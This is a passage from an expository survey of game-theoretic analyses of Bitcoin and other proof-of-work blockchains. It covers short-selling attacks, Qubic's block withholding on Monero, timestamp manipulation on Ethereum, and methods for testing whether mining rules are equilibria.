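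In 2013 Kroll and colleagues thought nobody could take a large enough short position to justify an attack. The derivatives market has grown since then. Budish put the value of open Bitcoin futures on the main American exchanges at about $160 million in June 2018. By 2025, open positions in Bitcoin derivatives across all exchanges had peaked at about $56 billion, according to David Rosenthal's blog post *Sabotaging Bitcoin* (2025). At the price of early November 2026, the 158,000 bitcoin would be worth about $12 billion.

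Rosenthal was replying to Soroush Farokhnia and Amir Goharshady, who argued in 2024 that an attacker could short bitcoin, reverse several blocks and profit from the panic. They estimated that enough hardware for a majority of the mining power would cost $6.77 billion, far less than the annual trade in derivatives.

Rosenthal makes a strong case that an outsider could not do this. Even a slower attack with 30% of the total mining power would require all the machines the leading manufacturer can spare over two years, and 9.5 gigawatts of electricity. To make double its costs from a 20% fall in the price, the attacker would need a short position of about $83 billion, more than the whole market.

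The argument against an insider attack is weaker. A pool that already has 30% of the mining power needs 17 days on average to reverse six blocks, and has a 95% chance of doing so within 34 days. In that time it could give up 4,590 bitcoin in rewards. Rosenthal adds a loss of 15,750 bitcoin if the price stays 20% lower for a year, but that figure is roughly the number of blocks such a pool finds in a year. A fifth of the rewards on those blocks is only about 9,850 bitcoin. If the price fell 20%, a short position of around 72,000 bitcoin would cover both losses. At the prices in the post, that position is about $7 billion, an eighth of the market at its peak.

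The difficulty of keeping a short position open might rule out an insider attack, even though the size of the market does not. Exchanges close a short position when the price rises too far. Rosenthal calculates that in nine of the twelve months of 2025, they would have closed a short position worth ten times the money put down within the month. Exchanges may also cut the winners' profits after a crash if the losers can't pay. The pool would also have to mine in secret, which would reduce the network's visible mining power by 30%, compared with a largest drop of 16% in the previous year.

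### Whether a proof can allow for outside gains

Ford and Böhme draw a general conclusion from such possibilities in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* (2019). Suppose someone proves that a system is secure as long as its participants are rational, meaning that they maximise what they earn inside it. Anyone can join an open system without revealing their other interests, and a participant with a large enough outside bet can gain overall by doing something that loses money inside the system. A participant who is rational overall would then violate the proof's assumption. Including one such bet in the model doesn't solve the problem, because somebody can always offer a larger one.

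Against a claim that Bitcoin is incentive compatible whatever else its miners own or want, this argument seems correct. No finite mining reward can outweigh every possible outside gain. But most results in this literature are conditional on stated payoffs, and those results are still informative because they show how large the outside gain has to be. If V_i(s) is what miner *i* gains outside the protocol from strategy *s*, universal compliance remains an equilibrium as long as

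V_i(s) ≤ U_i(C) − U_i(s_i, C₋ᵢ) for every miner *i* and every strategy *s*,

with U_i now measured in money. The right side is what the miner loses inside the protocol by deviating. For example, selfish mining with 27% of the power and γ = 0 reduces a pool's share from 27% to 22.5%. Once the difficulty has adjusted, this costs the pool about 20 bitcoin a day, or $1.5 million. The pool would withhold blocks only if someone outside made it worth more than that.

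Bonneau and colleagues defend modelling incentives for a different reason. Anonymous participants cannot reach agreement without some extra assumption, and in Bitcoin the assumption is that most miners respond to incentives. Without it, we would have to assume that a majority follows the rules for no stated reason, which is no easier to verify.

The most useful evidence on the size of real outside gains would be the short positions that large miners and pool operators hold, compared with their coins and machines, but exchanges rarely publish who holds what. Price movements after known attacks would show how much a saboteur could earn, and the market for used machines after the 2028 halving would show how cheaply an outsider could get a majority. Some outside gains are already large enough to matter on small currencies. Bonneau and colleagues report that Eligius, a Bitcoin pool, destroyed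 a new rival currency called CoiledCoin, whose block rewards can hardly have been the motive.

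## What miners have done on live blockchains

Showing that a deviation would be profitable doesn't show that miners use it. Withholding is hard to detect because a withheld block looks like any other once its finder publishes it. The best-documented case is a 2025 campaign on Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom. There is also strong evidence of a different deviation on Ethereum, but little evidence of withholding on Bitcoin.

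### Qubic's campaign on Monero

Qubic is a blockchain network that directs its miners' computers to outside tasks. In the summer of 2025 it used them to mine Monero, sold the coins, and spent the money on buying back its own token and paying its miners bonuses. On 12 August it announced that it had 51% of Monero's mining power. According to The Defiant's *Monero Faces Network Reorg as Community Split over Qubic’s Role*, six consecutive blocks had just been replaced, and several exchanges paused withdrawals.

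To check the claim, Lee and Kim had to work out which blocks were Qubic's, because Monero blocks carry no pool name and rewards go to one-time addresses. They began with orphaned blocks they could trace to Qubic and found two patterns in a field that miners vary when searching for a valid hash. These patterns matched 13,000 blocks. A list that Monero users had separately compiled by monitoring Qubic's network contained 12,989 of these blocks, plus 782 that the patterns had missed. After each week, Qubic also published view keys, which show whether a reward went to its addresses.

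By this count Qubic found 13,782 of the 58,944 blocks observed up to 17 October, including orphaned ones, or 23.38%, which Lee and Kim take as its average mining power. Its share passed 50% in a few single hours but never reached 51% over a day or a week, so it had no sustained majority. In *The Qubic Minority Report*, Deshe separately checked the day before the announcement, using a wallet that Qubic supplied, and found that Qubic had created 250 of 699 blocks, or 36%. Deshe is a vocal critic of Qubic, though the Qubic community paid for the analysis.

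### What the withholding earned

Lee and Kim counted orphaned blocks hour by hour to find out when Qubic was withholding blocks. They looked for stretches of at least four hours with two or more orphaned blocks in every hour, and joined stretches separated by six hours or less. This gave ten periods totalling 430 hours, in which Qubic's estimated share of mining power averaged 28.33%.

They estimated γ from ties between one Qubic block and one rival block. If another miner found the next block, its parent showed which of the two that miner had chosen. The weekly estimates were close to zero. Qubic's blocks usually had earlier timestamps than their rivals but reached other miners later, as expected if Qubic released them only in response to a rival.

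With 28.33% of the power and γ at zero, the selfish mining formula predicts that Qubic would get 24.56% of the blocks in the chain. It got 25.75%, slightly more than predicted but less than it would have earned by complying. The orphaned block counts are consistent with this. Over the ten periods, Qubic lost 1,106 of its 4,345 blocks and the other miners lost about 1,650 of their 11,000, so Qubic accounted for 40% of the orphaned blocks, well above its share of the power.

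Qubic recovered part of the loss through the lower difficulty that followed each period. Monero adjusts its difficulty continuously, so a withholding miner doesn't have to wait two weeks for the difficulty to fall, as it would on Bitcoin. Lee and Kim estimated the benefit by adding enough imaginary blocks to each period to restore the normal rate, then recalculating the difficulty in the gap that followed. Qubic earned about 462 more blocks in the gaps than it would have at the recalculated difficulty. Over the periods and gaps together, it had 11,045 accepted blocks, 4.0% fewer than the 11,505 expected from honest mining.

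These figures may overstate Qubic's shortfall in chain share for two reasons. Choosing periods by their orphan counts may pick out hours when Qubic was unlucky, though the total with the gaps is less affected because it covers 88% of Qubic's accepted blocks. The nodes may also have missed some of the other miners' orphaned blocks, which would make Qubic's power look too high. But to remove the shortfall over the ten periods, the nodes would have had to miss about 1,500 of those blocks, nearly as many as they recorded.

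### A loss that the theory predicts

The campaign's overall result agrees with the theory. With γ at zero, a miner needs more than a third of the mining power to profit from withholding, and Qubic averaged less than that. The overall result is therefore little evidence of whether withholding pays above that threshold. The individual periods are more informative, so the third column below applies the formula to Qubic's estimated power in each one.

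| Period | Estimated power | Predicted share of the chain | Actual share | Blocks in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.3% | 37.3% | 38.0% | 508 |
| 2 | 38.3% | 44.0% | 28.0% | 132 |
| 3 | 33.8% | 34.2% | 35.9% | 326 |
| 4 | 33.7% | 34.0% | 33.3% | 507 |
| 5 | 31.8% | 30.5% | 28.9% | 605 |
| 6 | 32.2% | 31.3% | 30.8% | 769 |
| 7 | 32.6% | 32.0% | 31.2% | 634 |
| 8 | 26.1% | 21.0% | 22.9% | 7,429 |
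| 9 | 34.4% | 35.3% | 34.4% | 617 |
| 10 | 23.8% | 17.9% | 19.1% | 1,053 |

Qubic's share of the chain beat the honest baseline in periods 1 and 3. If success is measured instead by coins earned at the normal block rate, the two successful periods are 3 and 9.

Qubic's estimated power was above a third in five of the periods, which together cover only about three days. It earned 728 of the 2,090 blocks in the chain during those periods. Complying would have earned it about 723, and the formula predicts about 750. Chance could easily move the result by 20 blocks in either direction, so we can't tell from these periods whether withholding pays above the threshold.

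Qubic also made mistakes that the formula doesn't allow for. In period 2 it lost all 14 of its observed ties, and six times in about 95 minutes it mined two blocks on the same parent, which wastes one of them. Lee and Kim suspect that it had failed to coordinate its miners. Later it often published while still two blocks ahead, which avoids risky ties but gives up some of the possible gain.

Qubic also had trouble keeping its blocks secret. Monero users joined its network, reconstructed some of the hidden blocks and tried to publish them first. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages and then leaving out the transactions until it was ready to release a block. Bahrani and Weinberg had argued that a public pool would struggle to hide a plan to withhold blocks.

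Mining rewards may not have been Qubic's main aim. The campaign brought it publicity, and The Defiant reported that its token rose by nearly 30% in the week of the announcement. The Bitcoin developer Peter Todd suggested that Qubic wanted to cut other miners' income so that they would join its pool or quit. A Goldfinger attack, in which the attacker profits from damage to the currency, is also possible. But from 1 August to 17 October, Monero's price fell only 1.0% and Qubic's token lost 43.2%, so Qubic apparently made no lasting gain from either price.

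### False timestamps on Ethereum

On Ethereum, which used proof of work until September 2022, a large pool found a profitable deviation that didn't involve withholding blocks. Ethereum set the difficulty of each block separately, based on the time between the block's timestamp and its parent's. A gap of less than 9 seconds made a block slightly harder to find than a gap of 9 to 18 seconds. If two blocks competed at the same height, the harder one won because its branch had more work.

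Yaish, Stern and Zohar describe in *Uncle Maker* how a miner could exploit this. Suppose the newest block has a gap of 9 to 18 seconds. For the next nine seconds, the miner ignores it and tries to build a rival on the same parent, with a false timestamp that makes the rival's gap less than 9 seconds. If the miner succeeds, the rival replaces the other block. They prove that the attempt is as likely to succeed as an honest attempt to find a block, so the miner finds as many blocks as before. Its share rises because other miners lose some of theirs. With no losses to recover, a miner of any size should profit from the deviation.

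F2Pool, then Ethereum's second-largest pool, manipulated its block timestamps for two years. None of its blocks had a timestamp gap divisible by 9 seconds. The difficulty stepped down at those values, so a miner that wanted a higher difficulty would report a gap of 8 seconds instead of 9. With a block about every 13 seconds, roughly one gap in 13 should be divisible by 9, and even a few hundred blocks without one would be almost impossible by chance. *Timestamp Manipulation* (2025) reports that a co-founder of F2Pool acknowledged the manipulation.

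*Uncle Maker* (2023) calls this the first evidence that miners had manipulated a major consensus mechanism. In *Staircase Unrestricted Uncle Maker Attack*, Nakamoto-JJ later reported similar gaps and surges in the timestamps of four pools. One was on Ethereum in September 2022. The other three were on chains that continued with proof of work, one on Ethereum PoW and two on Ethereum Classic, and their data are from October 2025. Nakamoto-JJ considers manipulation "highly likely" in all four cases, and also suggests that the pools used a more aggressive version of the attack, which in the post's model gives a miner with 25% of the power a third of the rewards. The second claim is less certain because several strategies could leave similar patterns.

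F2Pool's behaviour is good evidence that a large pool will break the rules when doing so is profitable, safe and hard to notice. It is much weaker evidence about selfish mining, which puts the deviator's own blocks at risk. It also doesn't show whether exposure hurts a deviator. Bahrani and Weinberg could not tell whether the exposure had harmed F2Pool or lowered the price of Ethereum's currency, and Ethereum abandoned mining about a month after the pool was exposed.

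### Testing for runs of blocks

F2Pool's manipulation was visible in the accepted chain. Selfish mining should also leave a trace there, because a selfish miner often publishes several blocks together. Li, Campajola and Tessone tested for such a trace on Bitcoin, Litecoin, Ethereum, Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash, first in a 2022 preprint and then in *Statistical detection of selfish mining in proof-of-work blockchain systems* (2024).

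Their null hypothesis, the assumption they test, is that the finder of each block is independent of who found the earlier ones. This is far from true under selfish mining. In the earlier example of a miner with 30% of the power and γ = 1/2, about 57% of the miner's blocks in the chain are followed by another of its own. If the order were random, the figure would be about 33%. According to Bahrani and Weinberg's summary of the preprint, all five blockchains departed from the null hypothesis to some degree.

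Bahrani and Weinberg object that runs of blocks by the same miner can become more common without any withholding. Suppose two miners find blocks at nearly the same time and each keeps working on its own. A miner's block is then more likely to survive if the same miner finds the next one. The preprint acknowledged that its null hypothesis could fail for reasons other than selfish mining.

The objection is correct, but the effect is small. Suppose an honest miner with 30% of the mining power always favours its own block in a tie, while the others split evenly. Even if one block in 60 had a rival, as on Bitcoin in 2013, the miner's chance of adding the block directly after its own would rise only from 30% to about 30.3%. One year of Bitcoin blocks would be too few to detect that difference reliably, but ten years might be enough.

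Changes in mining power can matter more. If a pool has 20% of the power for half the period and 40% for the other half, its average share is 30%, but about 33% of its blocks directly follow another of its own. Rejecting the null hypothesis is therefore a reason to look more closely at a miner, including at the size of the departure and at orphaned blocks, which this test leaves out.

### Foundry's seven blocks in a row

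Foundry USA mined a suspicious run of blocks in March 2026, when it beat AntPool and ViaBTC in a Bitcoin fork. Some observers suspected selfish mining because hardly anyone had seen Foundry's first two blocks before its third arrived. In *Two block reorg at height 941880*, the pseudonymous developer b10c (2026) collected evidence that points to ordinary bad timing.

A Foundry member supplied the instructions the pool had sent its miners. When AntPool's block arrived, Foundry told its miners to extend it, then about a second later switched them to a Foundry block at the same height. Foundry did the same 112 seconds later with ViaBTC's block. A selfish miner with a hidden block would have had no reason to work on a rival's block, even for a second. One monitor also received an announcement of Foundry's first block within three seconds of AntPool's, long before the second pair of blocks, so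 Foundry had not kept it secret.

The blocks remained almost invisible because a Bitcoin node that already has one block at a given height stores a second one but doesn't announce it to its neighbours. The monitor received announcements of AntPool's block from 9,914 nodes and of Foundry's from 36. b10c reproduced the pattern in a small simulated network using the real Bitcoin software.

Foundry broke one part of the longest-chain rule, the requirement that miners stay with the block they received first. Doing so was in Foundry's interest. Its chance of finding the next block is the same whichever block it extends, but if it extends its own and succeeds, it keeps two blocks instead of one. The first-received rule is therefore not a best response when two blocks tie by accident. The standard game has no accidental ties, so this deviation cannot arise in it.

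### Why Bitcoin has seen so little withholding

Failure to detect withholding can explain only a little of its apparent rarity. If a miner with 34% of the power withheld continuously at γ = 0, about a quarter of all blocks found would be lost. Contributors to the discussion of the March fork put the normal rate of loss at around one in a thousand, so withholding on that scale would be obvious. Occasional or disguised withholding could escape notice, as F2Pool's false timestamps did. Records of when blocks first appear would help expose it. If one pool's blocks often appeared just after a rival's but carried earlier timestamps, as Qubic's did, the pool would probably be withholding.

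Size and connections are enough to explain why the pools operating in October 2026 do not withhold blocks. No other pool whose instructions observers could see built on Foundry's tied blocks in March, which suggests that Foundry's γ is near zero. At that value, Foundry would lose by withholding. One fork is a small sample, and a pool that planned to withhold would try to improve its connections. But observers can measure γ by recording which block each pool extends in every tie. If Foundry's γ rose above 0.41 and it still did not withhold, there would have to be another reason for its compliance.

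There must at times have been another reason. Bahrani and Weinberg point out that single pools have held more than a third of Bitcoin's power, including when they were writing in 2023, and GHash.IO once had a majority. The gain may have been too small to be worth the trouble. At γ = 0, a pool with 34% would raise its share to only 34.6%, after weeks of lower income, and would have to adapt its software and specialised machines.

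Habit may matter too. According to b10c's *Mining Pool Behavior during Forks*, AntPool does not switch to its own block in a tie, and nobody outside the pool seems to know why. If one block in a thousand has a rival and AntPool's is the later of the two half the time, switching would earn it about two more blocks a year, worth over $400,000 at the November 2026 reward. AntPool passes up this money even though the change is simple and carries almost no risk. F2Pool did change its software for extra income, so habit can't explain every pool's behaviour. If a pool above the threshold started withholding blocks after someone released ready-made software for it, that would suggest inertia or engineering costs had been holding the pool back.

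Large pools may also fear that withholding blocks could drive away their members or lower the price of bitcoin. One could test which fear matters by comparing a pool with a company of the same size that owns all its machines and so has no members to lose. If the company withheld blocks while the pool complied, the pool would more likely be complying for fear of losing members. If both complied despite being well above the threshold, fear of a price fall would be more plausible.

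The price evidence so far is weak. Monero fell by about 11% on 11 and 12 August 2025, but this was while Qubic was claiming a majority and exchanges were suspending withdrawals. Traders may have been reacting to the threat of a takeover, which is much more serious than the loss of some miners' rewards. A better test would be how the price responds when observers catch a miner with well under half the hash power withholding blocks, and no exchange suspends withdrawals.

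## How to test a rule by equilibrium analysis

Records from live blockchains show what miners did, but not whether they could have earned more by doing something else. To find that out, an analyst has to test the rule in a model. The test has seven steps:

1. Write the rule as a complete strategy.
2. Fix the players, their actions and information, the payoff, and the distribution of mining power.
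3. Search for the best deviation by a single miner.
4. Repeat the search for groups of miners.
5. If someone gains by deviating, work out how the others would respond.
6. Look for other equilibria.
7. Change the network delay and the payoff, and test again.

Searching for a single miner's best deviation determines whether the rule is at least weakly incentive compatible, and looking for other equilibria determines whether it is also strongly incentive compatible. The remaining steps show how much either result depends on the model.

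As a running example, suppose five miners have 30%, 22%, 20%, 16% and 12% of the mining power, and the rule is Bitcoin's longest-chain rule.

### Writing down the rule and the game

The rule "extend the longest chain and publish at once" doesn't specify what a miner should do in a tie or with a block already kept secret, so it is not yet a complete strategy. These gaps matter because a deviator's payoff depends on what everyone else does after the deviation.

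Sapirshtein and colleagues define a compliant miner's action in terms of two numbers. Let a be the number of blocks the miner has built since the last block that everyone accepts, and h the number the others have built. A compliant miner accepts the others' branch if h > a, publishes its own if a > h, and otherwise keeps mining on its current branch. This covers every pair (a, h), including pairs that never arise when everyone complies.

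The analyst must then decide what miners can see. In the standard game, as Mueller-Frank and colleagues define it, a miner can't see other miners' secret blocks or which block they are working on. In *Blockchain Mining Games*, every miner knows about every block, which makes exact proofs easier but leaves out secrecy.

The definition of the payoff also has to cover cases where a miner's share of the chain never converges. For example, a deviator could make its share swing between 20% and 40% forever, in longer and longer phases. Sapirshtein et al. and Mueller-Frank et al. both use the lower limit, so this deviator's payoff would be 20%.

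### Turning the search into a one-player problem

Mueller-Frank and colleagues point out that an analyst cannot confirm an equilibrium in the mining game by checking that no player gains from changing a single move, although this check works in many repeated games. The payoff is a long-run average, so no single move affects it, and the analyst has to compare whole strategies.

The search is manageable because all the other miners comply, so their behavior is predictable. The deviator's problem is very close to a Markov decision process, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action, and the current state and action determine the probability of each next state and reward.

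In the version that Sapirshtein and colleagues solve, the state consists of a, h and a label. The deviator has up to four actions:

- Adopt: give up its own branch and accept the others'.
- Override: publish h + 1 blocks, so that everyone switches to its branch. This requires a > h.
- Match: publish h blocks just after the others find one, which creates a tie.
- Wait: publish nothing and keep mining.

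The label records whether matching is possible. It is possible if the others found the latest block, because the deviator can still get a competing block to some of them first. If the deviator found the latest block, the others already have their own block, so it is too late to match. A third value of the label means that a tie is already under way.

Suppose the miner with 30% has one secret block, the others have just found a block, and γ is 1/2. If the miner matches, it has a 30% chance of finding the next block. The other miners have a 35% chance of extending its block and a 35% chance of extending the rival block. The method calculates such chances for every state and action, and searches for the plan that does best overall.

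### From a share to an average

Standard software for these problems maximises an average reward per step. A share of the chain is a ratio of two averages, so the software cannot maximise it directly. Sapirshtein and colleagues get around this by guessing the answer. If the guess is ρ, they pay the deviator 1 − ρ for each of its own blocks that enters the chain and charge it ρ for each block of the others that does. With x blocks of its own and y of the others', it receives

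(1 − ρ)x − ρy = x − ρ(x + y).

This is positive exactly when the deviator's share, x/(x + y), is greater than ρ.

The earlier table for selfish mining with 30% of the power and γ = 1/2 had x = 4,470 and y = 9,205. With ρ = 0.30, the total is about +368, so selfish mining earns more than 30% of the chain. With ρ = 0.35, the total is about −316, so selfish mining earns less than 35%. The total is zero at ρ = 0.327, the share the formula gives.

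The algorithm does the same for the best strategy instead of a fixed one. For each ρ it tests, the software finds the strategy with the highest average reward. This average falls as ρ rises, and the ρ at which it equals zero is the largest share any strategy can achieve. To find that ρ, the algorithm starts with the range from 0 to 1, tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the answer, and repeats. At the precision used, this takes about 20 rounds.

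### Cutting off the long races

A race between two branches can last indefinitely, but a computer can handle only finitely many states. Sapirshtein and colleagues therefore stop each race when either branch reaches a maximum length, usually 75 blocks, and solve two versions of the problem.

The first version makes the deviator give up at the cutoff. Any strategy it finds can also be used in the unlimited game, so the best share in that game is at least as high. The second version gives the deviator more at the cutoff than it could have expected from continuing, so the result is at least as high as the true best share. The two results converge as the cutoff rises. They are already very close for most miners, but for a miner with 47.5% of the power and γ = 0, the strategy found earns 80.2% and the upper bound is 90.5%. The cutoff matters more in this case because races between nearly equal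 sides are often long.

To test compliance itself, they set ρ equal to α and use the overpaying version. Without network delay, a compliant miner faces only two situations, one where it has just found a block and one where someone else has. In one run they forbid the miner to publish the block it has just found, and in a separate run they forbid it to accept the block someone else has just found. If the best average reward is negative in both runs, every deviation earns less than α and compliance is the best response.

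### What an attack proves and what a bound proves

One profitable deviation is enough to show that universal compliance is not an equilibrium, even if a better deviation exists. The result also holds in any richer model where the same strategy is available and earns the same payoff against compliant miners.

A search that finds no profitable deviation doesn't prove that compliance is a best response, because it may have missed one. Proving it requires an upper bound on what any deviation can earn, and that bound holds only for the strategies in the model. Sapirshtein and colleagues model a deviator with a single secret branch. They argue that building elsewhere in the tree can't help, but acknowledge that part of the argument is informal. Mueller-Frank and colleagues consider it "far from obvious" that compliance is an equilibrium of their game, even if every miner is small.

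A bound can also be proved instead of computed. *Blockchain Mining Games* contrasts its own exact but conservative threshold of 30.8% with the computed one of just under 33%. The proof has no numerical error, but it covers a game in which miners announce their hidden blocks. Only the computed bound covers a miner with 32% of the mining power.

In the five-miner example, the largest miner's 30% is below the computed threshold if γ is 0, so no miner gains by withholding. If γ is 1/2, the largest miner can raise its share to at least 32.7% by selfish mining. The other four miners are below the threshold and cannot gain by deviating alone.

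### Testing groups

A Nash equilibrium rules out only profitable deviations by a single miner, but pool operators can coordinate. The simplest test for groups is to treat each possible group as one miner and run the search again.

The two largest miners in the example together have 52% of the mining power, so they can get the whole chain by ignoring everyone else's blocks, whatever γ is. Eight of the ten possible pairs have more than a third of the power and would gain by withholding blocks even if γ were 0. For instance, the miners with 22% and 12% would get 34.6% of the chain instead of 34%. If γ were 1/2, all ten pairs would gain.

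In *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs*, Kiayias and Stouka build groups into the definition of equilibrium. They call the payoffs virtual because a reward exists only in the participants' copies of the chain, and those copies may differ. A group's coins are worth something only if outsiders' copies include them. For every group of up to t participants and every deviation, the definition requires

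U_max(deviate) ≤ U_min(comply) + ε · |U_min(comply)| + ε′.

U_max is the group's payoff according to the outsider whose copy is most favourable to it, and U_min is the payoff according to the least favourable copy. ε and ε′ are small tolerances. The two sides of the inequality come from separate runs of the protocol, and it must hold with overwhelming probability, not just on average.

That last requirement can change whether a rule passes. Suppose a deviation doubles a group's income with a probability of 1% and otherwise reduces it by 5%. The group loses about 4% on average, so this deviation would not count against the rule in a test based on expected payoffs. But the rule fails Kiayias and Stouka's test if the tolerances are small, because a 1% chance of a large gain is too high.

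Kiayias and Stouka's results for Bitcoin help explain why earlier papers disagreed. If the difficulty is fixed and miners care about total coins, with or without subtracting costs, compliance passes the test even against a group of all but one of the participants, which agrees with Kroll and colleagues. If the difficulty is fixed but miners care about their share, compliance fails, as Eyal and Sirer found. If the difficulty adjusts, it fails for both kinds of payoff. Kiayias and Stouka also assume that a deviating group can always deliver its blocks first, so γ is effectively 1 and even the miner with 12% could raise its share to 13.6%. In *Blockchain Mining Games*, the other miners stay on their own branch in a tie, so small miners have no reason to deviate.

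The positive result has a tolerance at least as large as the expected number of blocks per round. If a round lasts 11 seconds, roughly the time a block takes to reach everyone, that expected number is about 0.018. The theorem therefore can't rule out deviations that raise a group's income by 1.8%.

### Following the best responses

If universal compliance is not an equilibrium, any harm depends on what miners would do instead. A small deviation may be harmless if it goes no further, but it may do harm if it leads other miners to deviate too.

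In *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance*, Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias start with everyone following the protocol and let one participant at a time switch strategy. A switch counts only if it is a best response and raises the participant's payoff by more than ε. Their "cone" is the set of situations that such switches can reach, including the starting point.

The analyst then looks for a particular infraction, such as producing two different valid blocks at the same height, or abstaining, which means not trying to find a block during some time slot. A protocol passes the test for an infraction if nobody commits it anywhere in the cone.

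Karakostas and colleagues prove that a protocol passes for every possible infraction exactly when following it is an approximate Nash equilibrium. Passing for one infraction can mean much less, because every protocol would pass for an infraction that nobody can commit.

They find that universal compliance with a proof-of-work protocol is an approximate equilibrium when the difficulty is fixed and miners care about total rewards. The tolerance is on the order of δ², where δ is the chance that one try at the puzzle succeeds. Under these conditions, Bitcoin passes the test for every infraction. They add that the result does not extend to payoffs based on a miner's share of rewards, because selfish mining can then be profitable.

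But selfish mining is neither kind of infraction, because a selfish miner never stops mining and doesn't need to build two blocks at the same height. Bitcoin could therefore pass both tests while failing the weak definition of incentive compatibility. If the analyst counted hiding a block as an infraction, the five-miner example would fail at γ = 1/2 for any ε below 2.7 percentage points.

Adjustable difficulty may also lead miners to abstain from mining. Karakostas and colleagues cite earlier work in which miners skip some of their mining attempts in order to lower the difficulty, or take turns shutting down for a whole difficulty period. They leave open whether Bitcoin would pass their test under those conditions.

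The second switch is much harder to calculate than the first. Once the miner with 30% starts selfish mining at γ = 1/2, the miner with 22% gets about 21.2% of the chain if it keeps complying. Finding its best response would require tracking two secret branches, and the second miner can't see the first one's hidden blocks. The one-player method no longer applies directly, so studies of several selfish miners have mostly relied on simulations with a fixed strategy.

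### Looking for other equilibria

Analysts have no routine way to search for other equilibria, as they do for deviations. They usually guess a set of strategies and check that no miner gains by changing its own. If one such guess is an equilibrium with a different outcome, the rule is not strongly incentive compatible.

One such guess is the earlier equilibrium, in which each miner builds only on its own blocks. Here it gives the whole chain to the miner with 30%. Nobody switches branches, so γ makes no difference. Bitcoin's rule is therefore not strongly incentive compatible in this example under any assumption about ties.

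We can also calculate what each miner can guarantee itself, as in the earlier argument about a majority miner. By that argument, if the two largest miners act as one, they get the whole chain in every equilibrium. A miner with less than half the power can guarantee itself nothing, because the others could all ignore its blocks. These guarantees therefore don't rule out any division of the chain among five separate miners.

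In simpler games, an analyst can solve for an equilibrium directly. Kim and Seo do this for a game in which miners choose how long to wait for fees after each block, so a strategy is just a starting time. They solve for the largest miner first and work down, because each miner's best starting time depends only on the miners larger than itself. The full mining game has no such ordering, and a strategy must specify a move for every possible tree of blocks.

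### Changing the delay and the payoff

Without network delay, the analyst only has to check a compliant miner's response to one new block. Delay can also produce the deep accidental forks described earlier, where complying is not a best response, so the test has to cover those too. Sapirshtein and colleagues leave open how much a miner could gain by deviating in those forks.

Lost messages can create opposite incentives in different protocols. Karakostas and colleagues show that in some proof-of-stake systems, a participant whose turn it is to produce a block gains by making several competing versions, so that at least one gets through. A proof-of-work miner in the same network would do better to build its blocks one after another. The proof-of-stake problem appeared in December 2019 on a test network for the cryptocurrency Cardano, where operators ran several copies of their software to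 avoid missing their turn, and the copies created more forks.

The most useful change to the payoff is to add what a miner could earn by reversing its own payments. Sapirshtein and colleagues point out that a miner who profits from selfish mining can attempt this at no extra cost by always including a conflicting payment in its secret blocks. A miner below the threshold might also profit from combining the two. At γ = 0, selfish mining reduces the 30% miner's share to 27.3% and costs it about 12 bitcoin a day once the difficulty has adjusted. If it could steal more than that by reversing payments, universal compliance would no longer be an equilibrium.

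### Combining games across layers

Miners also receive payments from applications that run on a blockchain. Analysts usually treat these payments as fixed when they model mining, and usually assume that miners follow the protocol when they model an application. Both analyses can give favourable results even though miners have a reason to misbehave in the combined system.

For example, a contract might pay Alice if she publishes a secret within 20 blocks and otherwise refund Bob. Bob could bribe miners to leave Alice's transaction out until the deadline. If four of the five miners accept and the fifth, with 12% of the hash power, refuses, Bob succeeds only if that miner finds none of the 20 blocks, a probability of about 8%. If all five accept, he is certain to succeed. The miners who take the bribe still extend the longest chain and publish their blocks immediately, so they would count as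 compliant in the standard game.

*A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains*, by Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, connects the separate games. The application game produces a set of transactions, each with a fee and a release time. The network game determines how these transactions reach the miners. The blockchain game gives the probability of each possible order of the transactions in the chain, and that order determines what everyone earns. Players who collude are modeled as a single player with a combined payoff.

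An application is secure in this framework if its participants' expected payoffs do not increase when it runs together with the other games instead of alone. Rational protocol design also lets an analyst combine protocols, but Avarikioti and colleagues argue that it only covers replacing one component with an equivalent one, not how the incentives of several protocols interact. They also note that incentive compatibility does not guarantee a good design. A protocol that destroyed half of everyone's money could still be incentive compatible if nobody gained by deviating.

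### Verdicts for the five miners

The table shows the results of testing Bitcoin's rule for the five miners under each set of assumptions. Unless otherwise noted, a miner's payoff is its share of the chain and there is no delay.

| Assumptions | What the best deviation earns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Miners publish every block at once | No more than compliance | Weak |
| Miners can hide blocks, γ = 0 | No more than compliance | Weak |
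| Miners can hide blocks, γ = 1/2 | At least 32.7% for the 30% miner | Neither |
| Miners can hide blocks, γ = 1 | More than compliance for every miner | Neither |
| The two largest miners act as one | 100% instead of 52% | Neither |
| Messages take time to arrive | Slightly more than compliance | Neither, strictly speaking |
| Payoff is total coins, fixed difficulty | At most a small tolerance above compliance | Weak, approximately |

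The equilibrium in which one miner or group gets the whole chain exists in every row without delay, so the verdict is never "strong".

### What published analyses leave out

Most analyses carry out only some of the steps:

| Analysis | Can miners hide blocks? | Does it look for other equilibria? | Does it include delay or lost messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapirshtein and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, in a proof sketch |
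| *Blockchain Mining Games* | Only if they announce them | No | No |
| Mueller-Frank and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Coalition-Safe Equilibria* | Yes | No | Several blocks can appear in one round |
| *Blockchain Nash Dynamics* | Yes | Only those that best responses reach | Yes |

An analysis can't distinguish weak from strong incentive compatibility unless it includes a search for other equilibria. Papers omit this search more often than any other step, which is understandable because finding a profitable deviation already shows that the rule fails, and finding none is already a positive result.

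In their survey of game-theoretic tools, Azouvi and Hicks identify other gaps. Many proposals for new blockchains postpone the analysis of incentives, and those that include it often leave out participants who behave irrationally or have outside motives. Models that treat a coalition as one player also don't account for how hard it is for members to agree on a plan and trust each other to carry it out. In the five-miner example, that difficulty might well prevent the pair with 34% from withholding for a gain of 0.6 percentage points, but it is much less likely to stop the pair with 52%.

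### Which kind of equilibrium to require

Analysts also disagree about which solution concept to use. The weak and strong definitions use Nash equilibrium, which holds the other miners' strategies fixed when one miner deviates. Azouvi and Hicks describe a "non-myopic" version, in which a player expects the others to change their strategies in response. At γ = 1/2, the miner with 30% might then not withhold, if it expected the others to retaliate and leave it worse off. Biais and colleagues use Markov perfect equilibrium, which requires each strategy to remain a best response even after someone has deviated.

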